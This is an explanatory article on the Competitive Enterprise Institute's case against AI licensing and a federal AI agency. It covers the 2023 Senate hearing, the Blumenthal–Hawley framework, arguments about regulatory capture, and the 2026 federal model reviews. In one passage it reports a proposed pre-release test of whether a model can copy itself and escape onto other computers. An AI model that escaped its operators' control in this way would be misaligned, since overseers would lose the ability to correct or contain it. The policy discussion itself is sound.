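# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's case against AI licensing and a federal AI agency

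## The 2023 proposals and CEI's response

Under a licensing regime, a firm may not develop or release a product without permission from a government body, which can later withdraw it. Drug makers and builders of nuclear power plants in the United States work under such rules. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate panel that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a licence too. Several senators wanted a new federal agency to issue the licences, and two of them, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a version of the idea that September. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposed the idea from the start.

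Fred Smith founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. On its website, CEI describes itself as America's leading advocate of regulatory reform, which in practice means fewer and lighter rules. Its staff pursue that aim in banking, energy, labour, housing and transport as well as technology, so its opposition to AI licensing was predictable.

Because the dispute is about companies seeking favours from government, it is fair to ask who funds CEI, but the evidence is limited. In November 2026 the menu of CEI's website linked to a page on research independence and to several ways to donate, but not to a list of donors. Readers therefore have to judge CEI's arguments without knowing whether technology companies with a stake in licensing, for or against, help fund it.

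### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. Blumenthal opened with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in a software clone of his voice. Many senators believed Congress had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

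Altman was tentative in his opening statement, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said the government "might consider" a "combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". He became firmer under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant and revoke licences for AI tools. Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman's first was to "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors to check the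 results.

The reach of such a scheme depends on where the threshold is set. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though it would have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he said was harder. Pressed for examples, he offered two off the cuff, a model that could help create novel biological agents and a model that can persuade or manipulate people or influence their beliefs. The second is hard to reconcile with his statement to Senator Mazie Hirono earlier that morning that he wanted licensing for far more powerful future systems, not for the abilities of existing models. Another witness, Gary Marcus, had already described research in which talking to an opinionated language model changed users' views. Read literally, Altman's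 persuasion test might have covered chatbots already on the market.

He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other companies in the lead. He did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source efforts (in this debate, usually those that publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it), although they would still have to comply with some rules. He warned of burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He also told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would have the resources to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and that there was some benefit in having few developers to watch. That last remark was open to criticism from anyone worried about a cosy arrangement between a regulator and a handful of large firms.

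Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, went further than Altman. He wanted a Cabinet-level organisation for AI and a review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to make the case before wide release that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. The agency would also monitor products after release and could recall them.

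The third witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk is greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. But later that morning, when Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialised monitoring agency, she said "absolutely".

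The objection that CEI would adopt had already come up at the hearing. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. He said the rules might accomplish little but burden small companies so heavily that only big ones could comply. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal doubted the capacity of any new body. He told the witnesses that without money and scientific expertise, ten new agencies would not be enough, because "you guys will run circles around them".

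The reception remained largely favorable. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's newsletter article *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted the comment but concluded that the licensing plan was not ready.

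### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The subcommittee held a second AI hearing on 25 July, which Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) summarised as a display of bipartisan unanimity about regulating the technology. On 7 September Blumenthal and Hawley released their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five pillars:

- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body;
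- legal accountability for harms, through enforcement by that body and through private lawsuits, with a clarification that Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI;
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries;
- transparency, including disclosures about training data and accuracy, notice to users that they are dealing with an AI, and watermarks or similar technical marks on deepfakes;
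- protection for consumers and children, including a right to human review of some decisions and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The first pillar covers developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to file information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting adverse incidents.

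The framework's licensing requirement is broader than the one Altman had described. He had said that licensing was not meant for what models could do in May 2023, but the senators gave one of those models as an example of what would need a licence. He had also asked for room for start-ups and open-source developers, but the framework exempts neither. A small company selling facial recognition software would need a licence however little computing power it used. Blumenthal and Hawley set no numerical threshold, no deadline for decisions and no appeal process for rejected applicants. A bill could have supplied all of these, but in September 2023 a firm could not have worked out from the text whether it would need a licence.

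The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with parallel powers. It would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses, and keep a public database of models and serious incidents. The framework addresses capture in a single sentence, which requires "strong conflict of interest rules" for staff to limit both capture and the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees. The senators did not specify the rules, such as how long an official would have to wait before joining an AI company. Even strict rules would address only part of the problem Marcus had raised, since honest officials with no ties to industry can still write requirements that only large firms can afford.

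The framework also blurs the line between registration and licensing. The heading describes a licensing regime, but the first sentence requires companies to "register with an independent oversight body". Registration usually means telling the government who you are and what you make, and a firm can go ahead once it has filed its papers. Under a licence, the firm must wait for approval, which can be refused. Under certification, a public or private body attests that a product or a person meets a standard. Customers can look for the certificate, but sellers without one may stay in the market. (These terms are used loosely. An aircraft design needs a "type certificate" from the Federal Aviation Administration before airlines can fly it, so that certificate is effectively a licence.) Since Blumenthal and Hawley attached conditions and audits to their licence, their proposal is best read as a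 true licensing regime with registration as its first step. The distinction matters for CEI's case because *Rules for Robots*, its main paper on the subject, treats registration and certification as less burdensome than licensing, though it defines none of them.

The document was a framework rather than a bill. It listed what Congress should do but contained no statutory definitions or penalties. Six weeks later, Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) described officials as still scrambling to learn about AI while they drafted laws. That Congress passed no licensing statute. By the spring of 2026, the federal debate had moved to other texts, including a White House policy framework and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. Crews attacked both on CEI's behalf in *Welcome to the Machine* (2026).

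Altman's position had also shifted. In 2023, one of his three recommendations was testing before release. Testifying in the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). According to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release.

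### What CEI published in 2023

CEI first responded on the day of the May hearing, with a short statement by Jessica Melugin, who directed its Center for Technology and Innovation. In *CEI Expert Warns One-Size-Fits-All Regulation of Artificial Intelligence will Hamper Innovation*, she listed some "classics" on display. The first was that leading companies like rules that hold newer rivals "at bay", and sometimes request such rules themselves. She predicted that regulating AI would bring "rent seeking, crony capitalism and political motives". Rent seeking means spending effort to gain income through government favour instead of through better products. She added that the legislators had no idea how the technology works, and that private companies would respond to problems better and faster than regulators could.

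Melugin offered no evidence for these claims, which is normal for a same-day press statement, and some of them fit the hearing poorly. Neither proposal was "one-size-fits-all," because Altman's would have exempted models below a threshold and Montgomery's was built on different rules for different risks. Montgomery's company, IBM, was already established in its market, yet she was the witness who resisted a new agency. Melugin's description fits Altman much better, since he led the company with the best-known product and was asking for a rule that would bind companies trying to catch up. But this does not show why he asked for it. He would have given much the same testimony whether he sincerely feared the technology or wanted protection from rivals.

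On 25 July, the day of the subcommittee's second hearing, Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. criticized in Forbes a set of voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies. In the extract included in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Careful*, he warned that federal blueprints would "further cartelize the sector". In an August opinion piece for Fox News, Melugin urged lawmakers to identify actual problems first, face the trade-offs, and ask how likely a law was to solve anything.

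James Broughel, an economist and senior fellow at CEI, turned those demands into a four-step test in *Rules for Robots*, the only one of these publications that sets out an argument at length. *Rules for Robots* appeared in the autumn of 2023. It cites the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and other sources up to mid-September, and its survey of federal action includes the July commitments but not President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October, so it probably came out between those dates. Broughel was therefore answering the senators' framework as well as Altman's testimony. He counted the framework among the most specific proposals then available but opposed it, chiefly because he expected licensing to shield large firms from smaller rivals and open-source developers.

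Melugin and Broughel often make similar arguments, but their terms refer to different things. Melugin complains of rent seeking, which companies can do before any agency exists, for instance by asking a Senate panel for a licence. Broughel writes of regulatory capture, which happens to an agency once it is operating. Evidence of rent seeking would have to come from the conduct and motives of firms such as OpenAI in 2023. There was no AI regulator whose record could provide evidence of capture, so Broughel had to argue from older regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, and from economists' findings on occupational licensing.

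## Why CEI says licensing would protect established firms

In *Rules for Robots*, the main Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, Broughel argues that companies that deal with a regulator will try to shape its rules to benefit themselves and disadvantage their rivals. He expects this to be worst where a few companies dominate, as he thought Big Tech did in 2023. In his account, the resulting rules cost money that small firms find harder to spare, and the costs and complexity grow because agencies keep adding rules without repealing old ones. Fewer newcomers enter, and established firms keep a market they might otherwise have lost. Broughel calls this a "government failure", an inefficiency whose root cause is government itself. He spreads these steps over several parts of the paper, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

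### Stigler's theory of regulation

Broughel links licensing to capture by citing *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler treated regulation as something industries acquire, whereas many economists had seen it as an attempt to protect the public that sometimes went wrong. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. In return, an organised industry can supply the votes and money politicians need. Each firm gains enough from a favourable rule to lobby for it, while each consumer loses only a little and consumers are hard to organise. Stigler predicted that any industry or occupation with enough political power would use it to control entry.

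One part of the theory fits CEI's case less well. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than their market share suggests. When the US government rationed oil imports, it gave small refiners larger quotas for their size than big refiners. His theory therefore predicts that firms already in a market will combine against newcomers, but not that the biggest of them will always beat the smallest. An AI start-up that already sells a product might win lenient terms from a licensing body, but a company that doesn't exist yet can't lobby for them.

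### Who bears a fixed cost

In *The Disproportionate Burden of Federal Regulation on Small Businesses*, a submission to a Senate committee, Broughel (2023) explained that regulation often requires spending that does not vary with a firm's sales. A small firm has less revenue over which to spread that spending.

Suppose, for illustration, that obtaining and keeping an AI licence costs every firm $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice.

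| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A licence without an exemption would probably put the smallest firm out of business or stop anyone from founding it. An exemption would answer that part of Broughel's argument, but not the part about access. Large firms would still help write the tests, and a growing company that crossed the threshold would have to pass them. It would also have to wait for approval, perhaps with only one product to sell, while those large firms kept selling models the agency had already approved.

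Another weakness of a revenue threshold is that it would exempt a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales, even if that laboratory were training one of the most capable models in the world. A threshold based on computing power would cover the laboratory, but a $5 million licence would add only 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run. The price of chips and staff already keeps far more firms out of frontier development than a cost of this size could, and the risk of delay or refusal is a more serious worry for frontier developers. The argument about cost applies best to the small sellers of facial recognition software that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have covered.

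Actual regulatory costs are less uneven than those in the example. Broughel's submission cites a 2023 study by Shikhar Singla, which estimates that regulation costs small firms an average of $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246, a gap of about 73%. Singla also estimates that when regulatory costs double, large firms' establishments, employees and wages grow by 1.2 to 1.9%, while those of small firms shrink by 1.4 to 1.6%. He estimates that the uneven burden explains 31 to 37% of the rise in industry concentration and markups between 1970 and 2018. These results support the direction of CEI's claim, but they are little help in estimating the size of the effect for AI because they cover regulation of all kinds, with environmental and transport rules the most expensive.

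Unlike *Rules for Robots*, the submission distinguishes between economic and social regulation. Broughel and Robert Hahn surveyed research from many countries in 2021 and found a consensus that economic regulation, such as price controls and barriers to entry, hampers growth. The effects of social regulation, which includes most safety rules, were more ambiguous, largely because researchers had studied them less. An AI licence would be a barrier to entry with a safety purpose, so it fits both categories.

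Broughel reports that, by the government's own count, more than 900 federal regulations a year have affected small businesses in recent years, or about 20 to 30% of those issued. That makes it reasonable to fear that rules will accumulate. But a new AI agency would start with no old rules, so accumulation would matter more after its first decade than at the start.

### Open-weight developers

*Rules for Robots* predicts that licensing would "hobble" the open-source movement, which Broughel says could loosen the hold of large technology companies. He does not explain how the damage would occur, but one possible reason is that volunteers who jointly improve an open-weight model (called open source in the 2023 debate) may have no company that could apply for a licence, pay for tests or report incidents. The original developer cannot supervise strangers who download and alter its model.

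The objection is strong for community projects but fairly weak for large companies that publish their weights, such as Alibaba, because they could apply for a license like any other company. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall weights once copies have spread. This is a reason to expect licensing to be harsh on open-weight developers, but it is equally a reason to want a check before they publish.

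### Barbers, nurses and AI models

Broughel's direct evidence on licensing comes from occupations. He cites a 2015 report by the Treasury, the White House Council of Economic Advisers and the Department of Labor for the claim that occupational licensing creates barriers to entry. He cites a 2017 review by Patrick McLaughlin, Matthew Mitchell and Anne Philpot of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, for the claim that it often brings little or no improvement in quality or safety. He adds that licensing can discriminate against foreigners and people of colour. The 2015 report is useful to CEI's case because it came from the Obama administration, which was not generally hostile to regulation. But the report also said that carefully designed licensing can protect health and safety, which *Rules for Robots* does not mention.

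The basic mechanism carries over to AI models. People already in a trade benefit when entry becomes harder, and they usually know more about the trade than officials do. In many states, working members of an occupation sit on the board that licenses it. A federal AI agency might not give AI companies seats, but it would need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies.

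The finding about quality applies less well to AI. A bad haircut harms the customer who chose the barber, and other customers hear about it. Advocates of AI licensing worry about harm to people who never chose the product, such as victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and customer reviews don't protect them. Studies of average quality are also poorly suited to showing whether a licence prevents a rare disaster. Nurses are a closer comparison than barbers because their mistakes can kill, but they too harm patients one at a time. Drug approval would be a better comparison, because the government judges a drug before its release. Broughel gives it one sentence, saying that "something similar" is true of an FDA model for algorithms.

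Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is a closer parallel for the effect on competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They found that websites used fewer vendors after the law took effect, and that smaller vendors lost more than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. Google gained relative to its competitors. This result strengthens CEI's argument because the law neither required a licence nor aimed to limit entry. The shift probably happened partly because websites preferred suppliers that looked legally safe. Exempting small vendors would not have changed that preference, and AI buyers might behave the same way if a government approved some models and not others.

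### Which companies wanted licences

*Rules for Robots* also questions the motives behind licensing proposals. Broughel writes that their primary aim "may be to choke off innovation from the open source sector". The companies' positions in 2023 give this only partial support. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, called for a new agency and licences nine days after Altman's testimony. IBM's witness had resisted a new agency at the hearing where Altman testified. Google, in comments to the Commerce Department that June, preferred to rely on existing regulators with technical help from a federal standards body. All four were large or leading firms that a barrier to entry might have protected, but only OpenAI and Microsoft supported a new agency.

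Altman's later change of position is hard to explain as self-protection alone. By May 2025, when he reportedly called mandatory vetting before release "disastrous", OpenAI faced more serious competitors than in 2023, so a company seeking protection from rivals should have wanted licensing more. But the Trump administration favoured deregulation, and a company could expect little benefit from asking it for a new agency. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may only have adapted his public position to the new administration.

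Whether a company supports or opposes licensing doesn't settle whether licences would help incumbents. A company can sincerely ask for a rule because it fears the technology and still profit from the rule, or oppose a rule that would have protected it because it dislikes the cost or misjudges the effect. Broughel's argument about barriers to entry doesn't depend on companies' motives and is stronger without claims about them.

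By 2026, leading companies were asking for something milder than a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published on 3 June. The blueprint would write the approach of state laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the federal centre that evaluates AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Such rules put little burden on the leading firms, which already do most of what is required. This outcome is what Broughel's first step would lead us to expect, but it could also have a more innocent explanation, that legislators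 copied practices that seemed to work.

### The case for approval before release

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues from industry and academia made the most careful argument for licensing in 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model after release, and that a model's abilities can spread quickly through copying or theft. Each of these makes it risky to wait for harm and then punish it. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that could include licences. They and Broughel both recognise the danger of regulatory capture but disagree about the benefits of licensing. Some loss of competition may be justified if a bad release could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but probably not if the main dangers are fraud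 and misinformation, which Broughel considers better substantiated.

A reader can also accept CEI's argument about entry barriers without ruling out AI regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, much as Broughel had, but it argued for technical and behavioural standards, with a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce them.

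### The "voluntary" framework of 2026

Until 2026 the argument concerned an agency that did not exist. That year the federal government began reviewing frontier models before release, without a licensing statute. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order asks companies to voluntarily submit unreleased frontier models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", the organisations selected for early access. Officials then assess each model's capabilities and risks. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) nonetheless describes the same section as groundwork for a mandatory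 system.

CEI responded the same day in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Crews said the order "correctly rejects formal licensing and preclearance", and Melugin said it "wisely stops short" of mandatory licences. Both feared what might follow, and Crews warned against arrangements that "privilege selected firms" or turn voluntary collaboration into "an unofficial system of AI governance".

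Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since no developer could overlook what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statement establishes that it changed its launch because officials asked. What would have happened had it refused can only be inferred, though the timing makes the inference reasonable. The Center, a progressive think tank critical of this administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been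 legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

The administration completed the review framework in early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) draws on news reports and people familiar with the process to describe it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several officials, rather than a single agency, share responsibility for the review, and a company may have to limit its own employees' use of the model while it is under way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". CEI's June statement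 predates both the export controls and the finished framework, so it does not assess either.

The framework's development closely fits Broughel's first step. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House on 4 August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relayed a report that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to release the text. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

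The later steps of Broughel's argument match events less well. If the framework leaves out open-weight models, as Nolan's sources believe, the delay and cost fall on the leading closed developers, and companies trying to catch up face fewer obstacles. Some open-weight developers fear the opposite, that customers will move towards models that look "government-approved", much as European websites moved towards vendors that looked safer. The harshest measure of the year fell on Anthropic, one of the three leading American laboratories. A captured regulator would be unlikely to pull an incumbent's best products off the market. Crews's complaint that government steers firms for its own purposes explains that episode better than Broughel's account of regulatory capture.

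## Why CEI opposes a dedicated AI regulator

A federal AI agency and a licensing regime are separate ideas, although Altman and the two senators proposed them together. An agency could collect incident reports, test models or enforce safety standards without requiring companies to get its permission to sell a product. Licences don't require a new agency, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides whether certain medical devices that use AI may go on sale. Someone can therefore accept that licences protect incumbents and still want "a focused expert agency", as Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, did in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

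The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) also opposes a federal AI agency. In *Free to Prosper* (2025), its agenda for the new Congress, under the heading "No Department of AI", CEI predicts "bureaucratic meddling" that would slow the technology. It urges Congress to rely on existing regulatory frameworks and keep their rules up to date. The reasoning behind that entry is mostly in Broughel's work, with some support from Crews.

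### One technology, many uses

*Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists a dozen kinds of AI risk, from data theft and biased hiring software to weapons. Broughel argues that rules suited to self-driving cars would make no sense for military drones or deceptive online content. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst outside CEI, made a similar argument against the agency itself. In a post on the day of Altman's testimony, quoted by the Washington Examiner, he said a general AI regulator would not understand the details of different industries.

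Wheeler agrees that a single set of rules would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and he contrasts video games with software that could threaten critical infrastructure. But he concludes that one agency should match its rules to the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency already regulates pesticides and power plants under different rules. Broughel's point is therefore a stronger argument against uniform rules than against a single regulator. Castro's point is harder to answer, because an AI agency would have to hire specialists in medicine, transport and finance or keep consulting the agencies that already employ them.

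The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, gave a different reason for a central body in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It argued that dangerous abilities arise in general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a particular use. Its examples included helping non-experts cause pandemics and scaling up spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim). A road safety regulator would see such a model only once a company had put it in a car. The Center also proposed a quick exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as software for transport or fraud detection. That would leave most of Broughel's list to existing agencies, so his argument from variety hardly applies to the Center's proposal. It is stronger against the Blumenthal–Hawley oversight body, which would also have covered facial recognition.

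### What existing agencies can and cannot do

Broughel borrows Adam Thierer's distinction between technologies "born captive", in fields the government already regulates, and those "born free". Diagnostic software is born captive, since medical device law covered it from the start. Broughel says agencies often have all the authority they need over such products. He thinks existing car regulation might be enough for many uses of self-driving vehicles.

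Wheeler supplies good evidence for this part of CEI's case. In 2023, four federal bodies responsible for consumer protection, fair employment, consumer finance and law enforcement announced that they would apply existing statutes to AI. A scam that uses a relative's voice, cloned from three seconds of audio, is still fraud. Wheeler argues in a piece published by Brookings that agencies need initiative rather than new powers to deal with abuses like this.

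Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers who favour restricting dangerous AI, concluded in their legal study *Governing AI R&D* that no federal agency had authority to impose general restrictions on frontier models before they were used in a regulated product. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance on AI risk and can set voluntary standards, but it cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing defence supplies, which Mark and Scher considered a risky basis for controlling the release of software.

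In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which suggests that officials can do more with existing laws than this analysis implies. Still, export controls are a clumsy substitute for safety standards that developers can read and meet in advance.

Congress would have to pass a law to close the gap, but it could give the power to an existing department instead of creating a new agency. The case for a new agency depends on whether officials scattered across government can build enough expertise. Marcus told the May 2023 hearing that there were too many risks and too much information to manage without a dedicated body. Wheeler similarly wants an agency to focus on AI instead of "bolting it on" to an older mission.

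### Whether officials can keep up

Broughel lists slow government as one of the risks of AI, because rules may fall behind the technology and leave regulators ill-equipped. Crews adds in *Welcome to the Machine* that expertise is "not reliably present" in federal agencies. He blames older regulators for keeping communications, aviation and electricity rigid and isolated from one another.

Wheeler starts from the same worry and reaches the opposite conclusion, that existing agencies are too slow and Congress should design a faster one. Under his plan, the agency would identify a harmful practice and set a deadline. Experts from industry, civil society and government would draft a code of conduct, which the agency could edit line by line, approve and enforce. An advisory group would then watch the results and start the process again when new problems appeared. Brokers in the United States already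 work under industry-written rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The plan would bring in knowledge that officials lack, but companies would help write the first draft of their own rules, which is an obvious opening for regulatory capture. (Google, Microsoft and Meta give money to Brookings, as a note under Wheeler's article discloses.)

An agency can do some of its work without foresight. The Center for AI Policy wanted officials to look for emerging dangers, including by tracking where the most advanced chips go, and compared the results to "smoke alarms". An official can test whether a model helps users write malware without having predicted that it would. CEI's argument is therefore strongest against detailed rules on how to build AI, and fairly weak against measurement and reporting.

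### An agency in search of work

Broughel also argued that a national commission to study AI regulation, proposed in a 2023 House bill, would "invariably end up looking for ways to justify its own existence". A permanent agency with staff and a budget would presumably do the same.

He offers no evidence for this, and "invariably" is too strong. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, promoted deregulation in the late 1970s and closed in 1985. Existing agencies also have reasons to enlarge their budgets and powers, so relying on them doesn't remove the problem and may multiply it if several claim authority over AI.

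In response to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that officials must define the harms they want companies to prevent before they can license AI developers properly. It suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures and accidents. Defining the harms and publicly counting them could limit the danger by helping Congress judge whether an agency still had useful work to do. CSET supported a new body only tentatively, and its executive director had told a House committee that "we may need to create" one.

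### Vague laws and the limits of delegation

Broughel warns Congress against "vague and sweeping" safety laws that leave the difficult questions to regulators. He wants elected representatives to identify the problem, compare solutions and justify their choice, even if that takes longer. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is a fair example of what he warns against, since it sets no threshold for which models would need a licence.

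Mark and Scher also set out limits that the courts impose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its rules, a test the Supreme Court stated in 1928. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that a law letting the EPA choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not allow it to make the industry shift from coal to other sources of energy. Mark and Scher have no doubt that requiring approval for AI models would count as a major question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), decided after Broughel's paper, the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

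These rulings give Broughel's advice some legal support, because courts could strike down an agency's most important rules if they rested on a vague AI statute. But the rulings require less of Congress than he does. Congress would have to make clear that an agency may, for example, restrict the release of open-weight models, but it could let the agency decide which models and when. The same doctrine weakens CEI's claim that existing authority is enough, because an agency that stretched an older statute to cover frontier models would be open to the same challenge that defeated the EPA.

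An AI regulator would also struggle to act quickly. A significant federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, then 30 to 60 days of public comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and then a second review of up to 90 days. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires another approval, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days. The steps they list add up to 268, apparently because their total leaves out the final 60-day review. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure, which would make the agency faster but give the public less chance to correct its mistakes.

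Broughel's alternative has a similar weakness. Congress generally knows less about AI than a specialised agency would, and a detailed statute is harder to amend than a regulation. If officials cannot foresee how the technology will develop, legislators cannot either. His position is consistent only if Congress passes few AI laws and limits them to problems that are already well understood.

### Crews and the danger of entanglement

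Crews objects to close ties between government and AI companies whether or not a regulator exists. His July 2023 article *Careful*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute excerpted, discussed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. He wrote that "Job One is to discipline AI's would-be regulators" because he thought the administrative state posed the main risk to society from misuse of AI. That autumn, however, Broughel listed voluntary agreements of this kind among the more encouraging recent steps.

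Crews expanded the argument in June 2026 in *Welcome to the Machine*, a reply to OpenAI's April proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI had called for research funding, new institutions to manage risk, and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Crews answers that federal agencies already use AI, pay for it and sometimes shield contractors from liability, so political decisions shape the industry even without a dedicated regulator. He calls this entanglement the "most imminent source of risk". He argues that subsidies and partnerships favour a few dominant firms and weaken competitive pressure, and that future administrations could use the same arrangements to control speech.

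He would therefore restrict the government first. The government would stop subsidising preferred technologies, protect fewer contractors from liability, and stop using AI for warrantless surveillance. He imagines forbidding federal deployments in one passage, but only asks agencies to reduce their own in another. He would leave private risks to insurance, contracts and competition.

Broughel is less absolute than Crews. He praises NIST's guidance and includes grants and tax breaks for responsible developers among the options officials should compare, whereas Crews would forbid subsidies and keep federal technical bodies from expanding. The two agree about government abuse of AI, and Broughel suggests that discussion of regulation should perhaps start there. But Crews also distrusts the existing agencies that CEI's 2025 agenda relies on.

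The private dealings between officials and leading developers over the 2026 review framework make his concern about entanglement credible. His evidence that regulation makes industries brittle is less convincing. He cites the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, but federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary then, and officials made some requirements mandatory only after the attack. His remedy could also worsen the ignorance he complains about, since officials who seldom use AI will have fewer chances to learn how it works.

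### Later proposals in Congress

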